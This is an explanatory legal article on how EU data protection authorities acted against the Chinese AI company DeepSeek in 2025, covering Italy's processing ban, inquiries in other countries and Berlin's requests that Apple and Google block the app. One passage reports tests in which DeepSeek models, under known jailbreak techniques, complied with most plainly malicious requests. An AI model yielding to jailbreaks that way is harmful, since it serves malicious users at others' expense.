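# European regulators' actions against DeepSeek and the EU's leverage over AI companies with no EU establishment

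## How EU data law reaches a company with no office in the EU

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops AI models and runs a chatbot based on them. In 2025, data protection authorities in several European countries took action against it. These public bodies enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Italy's authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Berlin's asked Apple and Google to block its app in Germany. Because DeepSeek has no office in the EU, the cases raise the question of how far European regulators can make such a company comply.

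### The chatbot and the weights

Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. ran the chatbot at its launch. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, addressed its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), to both companies at a single office in Beijing. Two weeks later DeepSeek (2025) published a new privacy policy that names only the Hangzhou company as responsible for users' data.

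On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Silicon Republic put it on a par with the leading American models of the time, at a claimed training cost of under $6 million. Within days, according to the Garante (2025), millions of people had downloaded the app. What they typed into it went to servers in China, and regulators worried that the Chinese state could access it. The law professor Christakis recounts in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the security firm Wiz Research also found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet that month, containing over a million lines of chat histories and access keys.

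DeepSeek also publishes its models as open weights, the numerical parameters of a finished model, which anyone can download for free and run without using DeepSeek's own service. Most carry the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. DeepSeek still releases models this way, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) includes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 among the open models of October 2026. Under a policy of 3 December 2026, described in the trade-press article *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek approves each model separately for its hosted service and for download. The two channels differ greatly for data protection law because DeepSeek receives the words of everyone who uses its service but nothing from people who run the weights elsewhere.

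### The targeting rule

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to a company with an establishment in the EU, meaning a stable presence, such as a branch or subsidiary, through which it actually operates. It covers the company's data processing in the context of that presence, wherever its servers are. DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU. Under Article 3(2), known as the targeting rule, the GDPR also applies to such companies if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The rule depends on where users are at the time, regardless of their nationality.

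Almost any website can be opened in Europe, so it is hard to define when a company "offers" something to people there. In its *Guidelines 3/2018*, final since November 2019, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, requires a sign that the company means to serve people in the EU; being accessible there is not enough. In one of its examples, an American tourist downloads a US news app while travelling in Europe. The GDPR does not apply, because the app's terms and dollar prices show that the publisher aims only at the US market. The GDPR does apply in another example, where a Turkish website sells printed photo albums in English, French, Dutch and German, takes euros and delivers to several EU countries. Other signs on the Board's list are advertising aimed at an EU country, a web address ending in .de or .eu, local telephone numbers, and references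 to customers in the EU. Authorities weigh the signs together, and several of them would prove little alone.

The Board's list is open-ended, and a listing in a country's app store seems to belong on it, although the Board doesn't mention one. Such a listing resembles delivery to that country, and a developer can remove it. DeepSeek told the Italian authority in January 2025 that it had removed its app from the Italian stores.

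Italy's authority had no doubt that the rule covered DeepSeek and applied it on 30 January 2025. At that date the company could still have argued otherwise, because its privacy policy existed only in English and its website was open to the whole world, though its local app-store listings and registered users in Italy were evidence against this. The argument became much harder to make with the policy of 14 February 2025. That policy has a section for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK, with a table of legal grounds in the GDPR's own terms, so the company evidently expects to have users there.

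The monitoring half of the rule is a weaker basis. In the same section, DeepSeek tells European users that it improves its models by "monitoring interactions and usage across your devices", but that wording may not be enough. The EDPB does not treat all online data collection as monitoring. It looks at the purpose, and above all at whether the company then profiles people or analyses their behaviour. Italy relied on the offer of a service, so it did not need to decide whether DeepSeek's practices count as monitoring.

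### A representative, which is not an office

A company that falls under the targeting rule must appoint a representative, a person or firm in one of the EU countries where its users are (Article 27). The only exceptions are for public bodies and for occasional processing that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so a chatbot with millions of users does not qualify. Law firms and consultancies can serve as representatives under an ordinary service contract, and one firm can act for many foreign clients.

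DeepSeek had no representative when it launched. It appointed one in late May 2025, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). Its policy of 10 February 2026 names Prighter Group as its representative for both the EU and the UK (DeepSeek, 2026).

The appointment of a representative helps authorities a little. They now have an address inside the EU where they can send questions, orders and fines meant for DeepSeek, and the representative must keep a record of the company's data processing and hand it over on request. Under the EDPB's interpretation, an authority can hold a representative directly liable only for its own duties, which are keeping that record and supplying information. If an authority fined DeepSeek €20 million and sent the decision to Prighter, DeepSeek would therefore owe the money, not Prighter. The appointment also does not give DeepSeek an establishment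 in the EU.

### Whom an authority can address, and with what

Authorities can use their GDPR powers mainly against controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. DeepSeek is the controller for its chatbot. A hosting firm that only stored the chats on DeepSeek's instructions would be a processor with its own security and record-keeping duties, and an authority could pursue it for breaching them. If the firm were in Ireland, for example, the authority would have a company in the EU to act against, which would matter a good deal in practice. The firm's presence would still not give DeepSeek an establishment in the EU, because the EDPB considers each company's presence separately.

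Article 58 gives every data protection authority the same powers. An authority can order a company to provide information, carry out audits and enter premises. It can issue a warning or a reprimand, order the company to bring its processing into line with the law by a set date, or suspend data flows to a country outside the EU. It can also limit processing temporarily or permanently, up to a complete ban, and Italy used this power. Formally, none of these powers depends on where the company is. But the right to enter premises is of little use when the premises are in Hangzhou, and Article 55 confines each authority's powers to its own country's territory.

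Fines have two ceilings:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Having no representative, failing to cooperate with an authority, poor security | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Processing without a legal ground, violating users' rights, disobeying an authority's order | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

In both rows, the percentage determines the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum is the maximum, so a company with little revenue can still be fined up to €20 million. The authority must set a proportionate amount in each case, considering, among other things, how many people the breach affected and whether the company cooperated.

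An app store that offers DeepSeek's app is normally neither controller nor processor for the conversations people have in the app. But app stores have duties under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms in the EU. Under the DSA, anyone may notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platform must then review the notice and decide what to do. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) acknowledged this when notifying Apple and Google of the DeepSeek app.

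### No lead authority

Under the EU's one-stop shop, a company with an establishment in the EU usually deals with only one data protection authority for its cross-border business, the one in the country of its main establishment. This lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the EDPB. The company must then carry out the final decision in all its EU establishments. Many large technology companies have their main establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is their lead authority. The *DPC statement on AI agents*, published on 4 December 2026, concerns the Commission's recent contacts in that role with several global companies about AI agents and the training of models.

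The GDPR's one-stop shop does not apply to a company with no EU establishment, even if the company appoints a representative in the EU. The ordinary rule in Article 55 applies instead, so each authority can act on its own territory. *Notification pursuant to Article 144*, a complaint of 28 January 2025 by the consumer groups Altroconsumo and Euroconsumers, set out this reasoning to the Italian authority and asked it to restrict DeepSeek's processing urgently.

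The EDPB treats the one-stop shop as a benefit that a company with no EU establishment forfeits. That is right in one respect, since DeepSeek may have to answer to authorities in 27 countries (and in Germany to those of the federal states). Any of them can open a case without waiting for the Irish regulator or circulating a draft decision, so a national authority is better placed to move fast against DeepSeek than against a company with its European headquarters in Ireland.

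The drawback is that no authority can decide for the whole EU. An Italian ban covers only people in Italy, so a user in Madrid is protected only if the Spanish authority also acts, and a company that ignores one authority has not defied the others. The authorities can still cooperate. *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app*, a public warning issued by Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate in February 2025, mentions cooperation with other European authorities. That month the EDPB also widened its task force on ChatGPT to cover AI enforcement generally. A task force can coordinate the authorities' actions but cannot issue orders.

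### One question, asked in three ways

Suppose a tenant in Rome gets a letter from her landlord raising the rent. She pastes it into a DeepSeek model, including the names and address, and asks whether the increase is lawful.

When a user enters a letter on DeepSeek's website, her browser sends it to DeepSeek's servers in China. The company states in its 2026 policy that it will "directly collect, process and store" users' data there, and Christakis stresses that no European controller or processor stands between the user and the Hangzhou company, which is the controller. Italy's authority can write to the company in China or go through Prighter. It can also issue orders, bans and fines, but their effect depends largely on DeepSeek.

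**Through a European cloud firm.** Suppose a French firm has downloaded DeepSeek's weights and offers its own chatbot, running on its own machines in France. The letter goes to the firm's data centre, and DeepSeek never receives it. The French firm is the controller and has an EU establishment, so the one-stop shop applies again. If the chatbot has users in several countries, the French authority leads and the Italian one takes part. The firm also has premises to inspect and, presumably, a bank account. If the tenant is instead at work, using a staff tool that her employer runs on a model rented from the French firm, the employer is the controller and the French firm is its processor. Italy's authority can then deal directly with the employer.

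An app with a European name can still send its users' text to China, because some apps pass each question to DeepSeek's own servers through its programming interface. DeepSeek says the developer of such an app is the controller of its users' data. If so, an authority can at least turn to the developer, who may well be in the EU.

She downloads one of the smaller models and runs it offline on her laptop, which has far too little memory for the full-size ones. The letter stays on her machine and no company handles it. The GDPR does not apply to what a private person does for purely personal or household purposes, so the authority has no one to contact and no reason to investigate. If she were a lawyer working on a client's letter, the exemption would not apply and she would be the controller.

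So a ban on DeepSeek's service, even if DeepSeek fully complied, would leave the model in use in Italy. That does not undermine the protection of the tenant's letter, which is safer on her laptop than in China. But some objections to DeepSeek also apply to copies run locally. Christakis cites tests of such copies that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in October 2025. When testers used well-known techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's models complied with 94 to 100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12% for American models. Data protection law does little to address this weakness in the safeguards.

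The GDPR is more relevant to how DeepSeek made the model. In January 2025, Italy's authority asked whether the company had collected personal data from the web for training. If it had, DeepSeek processed the data of the people on those pages, regardless of who runs the model now. It is less clear whether the targeting rule covers that processing, because the rule requires a link to the service offered in the EU and the EDPB wants each processing activity judged separately. The link is obvious for the chatbot, but a regulator would have to argue that it exists for a model DeepSeek trained in China and released worldwide for free.

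## Italy's order and the questions from Ireland and other countries

The Garante asked DeepSeek about its training data, among other things, on 28 January 2025. Two days later it ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

### From complaint to order in two days

Altroconsumo and Euroconsumers also dated their complaint 28 January. They raised six objections to DeepSeek's privacy policy. DeepSeek stored data in China without mentioning any of the safeguards that the GDPR requires for a transfer. It gave no clear legal grounds for using the data and too little detail on how long it kept them. It did not explain whether improving its models involved profiling users, or how users could have their data corrected or erased. It also said the service was not for under-18s without saying how it checked anyone's age. The groups asked for a temporary limitation on processing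 and a warning or reprimand.

The Garante does not mention the complaint in its order, so it is unclear whether the complaint prompted the questions. It listed them in a press release, *IA* (2025). It asked which personal data DeepSeek collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal ground, and whether the company stored the data on servers in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek used to train its models. If the company had gathered personal data from the web, it had to explain how it informed the people concerned, including those who had never used the chatbot. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer.

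On 29 January the two DeepSeek companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their processing. The Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in a second press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which announced the order and an investigation.

DeepSeek's reply makes some legal sense. The targeting rule covers companies that mean to serve people in the EU, and a company that has just withdrawn its app from a country can say it doesn't mean to serve people there. But the rule concerns the EU as a whole, and DeepSeek spoke only of Italy while its app stayed in the German app stores.

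The facts in Italy did not fit the argument well either. On 30 January, the Garante found that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores and that the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. But the website still worked, and people who had already registered could log in. DeepSeek was restricting new registrations, but it attributed this to "large-scale malicious attacks", not to leaving Italy. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek unquestionably offered its service to people in Italy. It did not go through the EDPB's list of signs of targeting, as a fuller order would have.

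### The breaches

In order no. 33 of 30 January 2025, the Garante declared DeepSeek's processing unlawful under the following provisions:

| GDPR provision | Duty | Fact on which the Garante relied |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Cooperate with the authority | DeepSeek's reply did not clarify the main aspects of its processing |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Inform people clearly and fully about the use of their data | The privacy policy existed only in English and lacked required information |
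| Article 6 | Have a legal ground for each use of data | The policy did not give the ground for each processing activity |
| Chapter III | Respect people's rights, such as access and erasure | With so little information, people could not properly exercise their rights |
| Article 32 | Keep data secure | According to the policy, DeepSeek stored the data in China |
| Article 27 | Appoint a representative in the EU | DeepSeek had not appointed one |

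Most of this came from the privacy policy, which the Garante dated 5 December 2025, evidently a mistake for 2024. Anyone could easily confirm that the policy was only in English and that DeepSeek had no representative.

The finding on Article 6 is less secure, because a company that breaches Article 13 by not telling people its legal ground may still have one. DeepSeek could have argued, for instance, that its contract with a user requires it to process the user's question in order to answer it. That argument would not cover training a model on the question, so the Garante would have needed to examine each use separately, and it had not yet had time to do so.

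The difficulty with the Article 31 finding is that the Garante found a failure to cooperate when DeepSeek still had 18 of its 20 days to reply. In the Garante's defence, DeepSeek had denied that the law applied to it at all, rather than asking for more time or sending a partial answer, so there was little reason to expect a different reply by mid-February.

The Garante named no technical fault in DeepSeek's security. It relied on the location of the servers, although the exposed database that Wiz Research had just found would have been stronger evidence.

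The order does not mention Chapter V, the part of the GDPR on data transfers outside the EU, even though the consumer groups had put transfers first in their complaint. Christakis and Raj think the Garante was right to leave it out. They rely on the EDPB's guidelines, under which data that a company outside the EU collects directly from users does not count as a transfer. The tenant in Rome who types her letter into DeepSeek's website is sending it to China herself. Article 32 still requires DeepSeek to keep the letter secure. Berlin's commissioner later based her action on Chapter V.

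### A "definitive" limitation during an open investigation

The consumer groups had asked for a temporary measure. The Garante instead imposed a "definitive" limitation on processing, meaning one with no end date. The order did not close the case, because the Garante issued it urgently, before finishing its investigation, and reserved the right to decide further measures at the end.

The Garante has been more cautious in other cases. Its annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), describes two provisional limitations on processing by foreign companies. One, in October 2025, concerned a service run from the British Virgin Islands that turns photographs of clothed people into nude images. The other, in February 2023, concerned a US company's chatbot. The Garante suspended that limitation in June 2023 and closed the investigation in April 2025 by giving the company 30 days to correct its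 privacy policy and age checks. It did not explain in the DeepSeek order why it went straight to a definitive measure.

The limitation covers all processing of the data of people in Italy in connection with the DeepSeek service. Storage counts as processing under the GDPR, so the order applies to chats DeepSeek already held as well as new ones. It binds only the two DeepSeek companies and is not addressed to Apple, Google or any internet provider. Irish Legal News' *DeepSeek now in sights of EU data protection watchdogs* reported that Italy had ordered the app's removal from the stores, but the order contains no such instruction.

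The order imposed no fine, but the Garante warned that if DeepSeek disobeyed, it would face a criminal penalty under Article 170 of Italy's data protection code and the higher tier of GDPR fines.

DeepSeek could appeal to the ordinary courts within 60 days, twice the time allowed to a company in Italy. The order says the appeal goes to the court of the place where the controller resides. It gives a Beijing address for both DeepSeek companies, so this rule doesn't identify an Italian court, and the Garante named no alternative. The wording looks like a standard formula that nobody adapted to a foreign company. DeepSeek's lawyers could presumably have found the right court from Italian procedural law, but there is no sign that they tried. The Garante's account of the DeepSeek case mentions no appeal, although its account of the US chatbot case does.

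### What changed for people in Italy

The limitation was to take effect when DeepSeek received the order, so the Garante had to get it to Beijing. The Garante followed the Italian foreign ministry's guidance and asked the Italian embassy there for help. The embassy passed the order to the Chinese foreign ministry, but warned that it could not guarantee that the Chinese authorities would deliver it, return proof of delivery or reply.

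The Garante nevertheless considers the order served, because DeepSeek behaved as if it had received it. According to the authority, DeepSeek partly complied by removing its app from the Italian stores, and it answered a request to block access from Italy by saying that this was technically impossible.

The answer about blocking is good evidence that the order had arrived. The app's removal can't show this, because it came first. ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* reported the removal on 29 January, the day before the order, and the Garante recorded in the order that the app had already gone. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, told ANSA at the time that he did not know whether the disappearance "was down to us or not". The Garante's questions of 28 January are the most likely cause, since DeepSeek mentioned the removal in its reply to them. At most,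 DeepSeek complied with the order by not putting the app back.

The claim that a block was technically impossible is hard to accept. Websites routinely block visitors from particular countries by checking their internet addresses. Some people could have got around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be elsewhere, but it would still have kept out most people in Italy.

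The Garante had no way to block the site without DeepSeek's help. A month or more after the order, according to the journalist Longo in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, people who had already downloaded the app could still use it, and the website was still available. The Garante had written to Aiip, an association of Italian internet providers that does not include the largest ones, such as TIM and Fastweb. It pointed out DeepSeek's breach but did not ask the providers to block the service, because Italian law gave it no power to require that. Aiip said it was open to talks, but its members did not block the service.

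Italian law does require internet providers to block sites that stream pirated football or offer illegal betting. According to Longo, the Garante was considering asking Parliament for a similar power and was also seeking help from the communications regulator, Agcom. It told his newspaper that if it could not block an unlawful service, "then it becomes impossible to enforce our measures". That fairly describes the problem with a company like DeepSeek, but the Garante regularly enforces its measures against companies in Italy. In 2025 it collected more than €37 million in fines.

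No later block of the website is known. Indirect evidence also suggests that people in Italy could still use the chatbot in late 2025. Cordone's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that the Italian competition authority closed a separate consumer case on 16 December, after DeepSeek promised clearer information about the chatbot's errors. That promise would have been of little use to Italian consumers if they could not reach the service. The Garante's annual report in mid-2026 still described the app as removed and did not mention a return.

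The ban remained in force in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj. The Garante's press summary of 2 July 2026, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), listed the ban first among the regulator's main actions of the year but reported neither a fine nor an end to the investigation. No closing decision has come to light since, so the investigation that was to follow the urgent order has lasted 22 months without a published result. DeepSeek has apparently paid no fine for keeping its website open to people in Italy.

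### Ireland's letter

The Irish Data Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 29 January 2025, a day after the Garante. It told Irish Legal News that it had asked about the processing of data on people in Ireland. Because DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, the Commission was not acting as lead authority and has no more power over the company than the Croatian or Portuguese regulator. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, said at the time that this made enforcement more difficult.

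The Irish Data Protection Commission's usual way of working with AI companies was also of little use with DeepSeek, which had launched its chatbot before the Commission wrote to it. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Commission's report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss new products with the regulator before launching them in Europe. The aim is to find serious risks while the company can still change the design. A company with its headquarters in Ireland has good reason to take part, because it will have to deal with the same regulator for years.

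A request for information is not a formal inquiry, in which the Commission decides whether a company has broken the law. As of January 2026, Christakis and Raj had found no public information on any follow-up to the letter. No formal inquiry has become public since, and it is not publicly known whether DeepSeek replied.

### Belgium, France and the Netherlands

In Belgium, the consumer group Testachats complained to the data protection authority on 29 January 2025, partly about weak protection for minors. Euroconsumers, to which Testachats belongs, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's overview, *DeepSeek* (2025), both report that the authority opened an investigation the next day. The authority itself confirmed only that it had received the complaint, and declined to give details. No outcome is known. Euroconsumers now marks its DeepSeek case as closed, but this refers to its own campaign, and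 its timeline ends on 31 January 2025 with no decision except Italy's.

A spokesperson for the French authority, the CNIL, said on 30 January that its AI department was analysing the chatbot and would question DeepSeek to understand how the system worked and what risks it posed to personal data. The CNIL apparently went on to open an investigation, since the Garante lists France, along with Greece and Austria, among the countries whose authorities did so after Italy's. No French findings are known.

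The Dutch authority issued a public warning on 3 February. Lewis Silkin reported that the authority also began an investigation into transfers of personal data to China, not only by DeepSeek, because it expected other Chinese chatbots to follow. This investigation has no known published result either. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, cautioned users about uploading other people's data, which could end up in China without those people knowing. That warning matters most to businesses, since a Dutch firm that pastes its customers' letters into the chatbot is a data controller, and the authority can act against it.

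None of these authorities has to publicise an open case, so they may have acted without saying so. But no order against DeepSeek is known from any of the three countries, or from Ireland. Regulators in Luxembourg and Poland also advised caution, Croatia's asked DeepSeek for information, and consumer groups complained in Spain and Portugal. Greece's inquiry, by contrast, had a documented result. Christakis and Raj report that the Greek authority issued an interim ruling on 21 May 2025, DeepSeek told it a week later that it had appointed a representative, and the authority then closed that part of its investigation.

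### Coordination through the European Data Protection Board

The national authorities discussed DeepSeek at the EDPB's meeting of 11 February 2025. A spokesperson said afterwards that several of them had already acted and that "there may be further actions in the future", according to The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025). At the same meeting, the Board widened its ChatGPT task force and planned a "quick response team" to help national authorities with urgent cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Expanded scope of EDPB task force regarding potential enforcement actions*.

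As the Garante describes it, the task force deals with generative AI cases outside the one-stop shop, including those involving companies like DeepSeek. Members are to share information quickly, help each other to issue joint public statements and, if they see fit, draft a report setting out a common position. So far they have mainly shared information about their national investigations into companies outside the EU. They have also considered collective action against such companies, and ways to combine the GDPR with the Digital Services Act.

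The task force was still discussing DeepSeek when the Garante wrote its annual report. It is not known to have published a joint statement or common position on the company, or to have announced collective action. Collective action could make a difference if DeepSeek cared more about losing access to the whole EU than to Italy alone. But if the company kept its website open, each authority would face the same difficulty as the Garante, unless its national law allowed it to have the site blocked.

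## Berlin's request that Apple and Google block the app

Italy's authority had found no way to block DeepSeek's website. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked Apple and Google to block the app, which they offer in Germany through companies in Ireland.

### From the demand to the refusals

On 6 May 2025, Kamp told DeepSeek to remove its app from the German app stores, stop transferring users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. Removing the app would have been easy, since DeepSeek had already removed it from the Italian stores in January, but it refused to do so in Germany. The app had a German description in both stores and worked in German, so Kamp had little difficulty applying the targeting rule.

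Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not have enforced the fine in China, as Matussek reported in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany*. She could also have issued a formal order limiting the company's data processing, as Italy had done, but her annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, does not mention one. Such an order would have been just as hard to enforce against DeepSeek, but it would have given Apple and Google a formal decision to rely on, which DeepSeek could have challenged in court.

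On 27 June, Kamp sent notices to Apple Distribution International Ltd. and Google Ireland Ltd., reporting the app as illegal content and asking them to block it in Germany. She had coordinated this with the commissioners of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection. She had also informed the Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste, which coordinates DSA enforcement in Germany. Authorities normally punish GDPR breaches with fines, and heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* called a block a novelty.

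Apple and Google both refused the request. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that by August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, while Apple had not yet answered. Neither company is known to have published its reasons. In her annual report, Kamp announced that she would complain to both companies under Article 20 of the DSA and might then go to dispute settlement under Article 21.

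That report covers only 2025, and no later step has become public, so it is unclear whether Kamp filed the complaints or whether Apple and Google reconsidered. The DSA guarantees her at least six months to complain after learning of a refusal. If Google formally refused her request in August 2025, that minimum period ended in February 2026.

A block would have stopped only new downloads in Germany. DeepSeek's website would have stayed open, and people who already had the app could probably have kept using it, as they did in Italy.

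### What a notice does

Anyone can send a notice under Article 16 of the DSA, so Kamp needed no special power to send one, and it did not matter that her authority is responsible only for Berlin.

The DSA defines illegal content broadly enough to include information that breaches EU or national law through its connection with an activity, such as providing a service. An app store listing can plausibly count as illegal content if the company behind the app breaks the GDPR, even if the software itself is lawful.

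The sender of a notice must explain why the content is illegal and state exactly where it is. The platform must then confirm receipt, assess the notice carefully and objectively, and tell the sender its decision and how to challenge it. If the platform blocks an app, it must also give the developer specific reasons.

A notice can also affect the platform's liability. A platform is normally not liable for illegal content that others put on it unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. But under Article 16(3), a notice gives a platform such knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a post denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in Germany, would often meet that test. A notice claiming that DeepSeek lacks proper safeguards for data it passes to Chinese processors probably would not, so Apple and Google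 could refuse to block the app at little legal risk.

Even without the protection, a store would be liable only if someone showed that another law makes it responsible for DeepSeek's breach. A December 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may make such claims easier. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* argues that national courts are now more likely to deny platforms immunity when content breaches the GDPR. But that case concerned personal data in an advertisement on an online marketplace. DeepSeek's listing contains none of its users' chats, so the ruling does not clearly help Kamp.

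The complaint under Article 20 would at least get Kamp a reasoned answer, because the platform must reconsider its decision under the supervision of qualified staff and explain the result. If it refuses again, she can take the dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21, but that body's decision does not bind the platform. Germany had certified two such bodies by the end of 2025. The Koordinierungsstelle's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) lists platforms they cover, such as Facebook, YouTube and Tinder, but neither app store. Kamp might therefore need a body in another EU country.

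### Who could compel the stores

An order to act against illegal content is different because the platform has to obey it:

| | Notice | Order to act against illegal content |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | Anyone | A court or public authority with the necessary legal power |
| What the platform must do | Assess it and tell the sender the decision | Carry it out and report whether and when it did so |
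| How to challenge the result | Complaint to the platform, dispute settlement or court | Court |

Article 9 DSA sets out what such an order must contain, including its legal basis, why the content is illegal and how to challenge the order, but the power to issue one has to come from another EU or national law. It is not obvious which law would give that power to Kamp. Her GDPR powers would not normally extend to an app store. It is also doubtful whether the commissioner of one federal state could order a block for the whole of Germany.

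German practice offers no precedent, as none of the 19 orders under Article 9 that the Koordinierungsstelle received in 2025 came from a data protection authority. Thirteen came from the state media regulators, four from the gambling authority and two from the police. The figures are incomplete because authorities do not have to report every order in criminal cases.

Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, supervises both stores under the DSA because the companies that run them are in Ireland. It could examine whether Apple and Google handled Kamp's notices properly, and penalise them if they did not. In late 2025 it opened similar cases against X over complaint handling, and against TikTok and LinkedIn over their systems for notices. But a store can handle a notice properly and still reject it, so enforcing the procedure would not necessarily get the app removed.

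Users in Germany can complain to the Koordinierungsstelle, which passes complaints about companies elsewhere in the EU to the regulator responsible. In 2025 it forwarded 255 complaints to other EU countries, 237 of them to Ireland. It can also ask the responsible regulator to investigate a company, and it passed on two such requests from the German media regulators that year. Kamp could suggest that it request an investigation of the app stores.

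The European Commission supervises both app stores as very large online platforms because each has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the wider risks of their services, including risks to privacy and data protection, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. Only the Commission can enforce this duty. It could therefore ask how Apple and Google check apps that send data to countries without adequate protection. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for misleading users about which accounts were verified. A case against the app stores would probably lead to general changes in how they vet apps, which might or might not require them to remove DeepSeek's. The Commission is not known to have opened such a case over DeepSeek.

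The DSA leaves national courts free to order a platform to end an infringement. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities take breaches to court, under rules set by each country. A judge could settle whether DeepSeek's processing is illegal, while neither the Irish regulator nor a dispute settlement body can decide that question in a way that binds the stores. But anyone suing Apple or Google would have to show that the law entitles them to a block, and no such lawsuit has become public.

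### Whether DeepSeek makes a "transfer"

Kamp based her notices on Article 46(1) in Chapter V of the GDPR. The EU has not formally recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a company that transfers data there needs other safeguards, and users must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. DeepSeek could not show that its users had these rights and remedies. Kamp also cited the Chinese authorities' extensive rights to access data held by Chinese companies.

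Christakis objects that Chapter V does not apply at all. He relies on the EDPB's Guidelines 05/2021, under which a transfer must meet three conditions:

1. The sender is a controller or processor, and the GDPR applies to its processing.
2. The sender discloses the data, or makes them available, to another controller or processor.
3. The recipient is outside the EU, whether or not the GDPR applies to it as well.

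In Example 1 of the guidelines, a woman in Italy orders a dress from a website run by a company outside the EU and enters her own details. This is not a transfer, because she is neither a controller nor a processor. A person who types a question into DeepSeek's chatbot is in the same position. Christakis is right on this point, so Kamp's general statement that DeepSeek unlawfully transfers users' data to China is too broad.

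But Kamp also makes a narrower claim, that DeepSeek passes the data to Chinese processors and could not show that the data remain protected there. Passing data to these processors can meet all three conditions for a transfer, even though the data are already in China. The GDPR applies to DeepSeek under the targeting rule, the processors are separate companies, and they are outside the EU. The guidelines' second example supports Kamp, because the EDPB treats the foreign clothing company's disclosure of data to a processor outside the EU as a transfer.

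The dispute therefore depends on whether any other company has access to European users' data. If the Hangzhou company runs its servers itself and gives no other company access, Christakis is right that there is no transfer. If a separate hosting firm or even a sister company handles the data on its behalf, Kamp is right that Chapter V applies, and DeepSeek would need safeguards for that disclosure.

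Kamp does not name the processors, but the available evidence favours her. In South Korea, DeepSeek stopped transfers to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, after the regulator there intervened. This shows that it had passed on some Korean users' data, but not that it had passed on German users' data. Its privacy policy for Europeans describes the movement of data to China as either "direct provision" by the user or a transfer by DeepSeek or a third party. Christakis himself accepts that there may be some transfers, and notes that DeepSeek has announced no risk assessment or extra safeguards for them.

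Even if Kamp is right, Chapter V covers only part of her concern. DeepSeek could end the transfer by moving all the processing onto its own servers in China, where the authorities could still demand the data. The security duty in Article 32, on which Italy relied, applies whether or not there is a transfer. It would have been a safer basis for the notices, although Kamp would have had to show why storing the data in China makes it insecure.

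### Notice or order

Christakis's second objection is to Berlin's use of a notice rather than an order, and it would stand even if Kamp were right about transfers. He argues that a notice pressures Apple and Google to judge complex privacy disputes, according to the summary of his article in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. An order would be binding, and a court could review it. He also warns that non-binding notices could make an app "illegal" in one EU country and acceptable in another.

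Kamp defends the notices as a pragmatic way to address serious data protection breaches by using the EU's digital laws together. She had already approached DeepSeek without success and did not expect to be able to collect a fine. She could send a notice immediately, and it required few resources.

The first part of Christakis's objection is convincing. Apple and Google had to take a position on a question on which a regulator and a law professor disagree, and they could not inspect DeepSeek's servers or its contracts with processors. A public authority is better placed to investigate this, and if it issued an order, it would be responsible for the answer. The pressure on the stores seems to have been modest, though, since both refused and neither is known to have been penalized. A smaller platform with fewer lawyers might have removed the app to be safe.

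His worry about differences between countries also applies to orders, as Italy's order shows. Replacing notices with national orders would formalize these differences without removing them.

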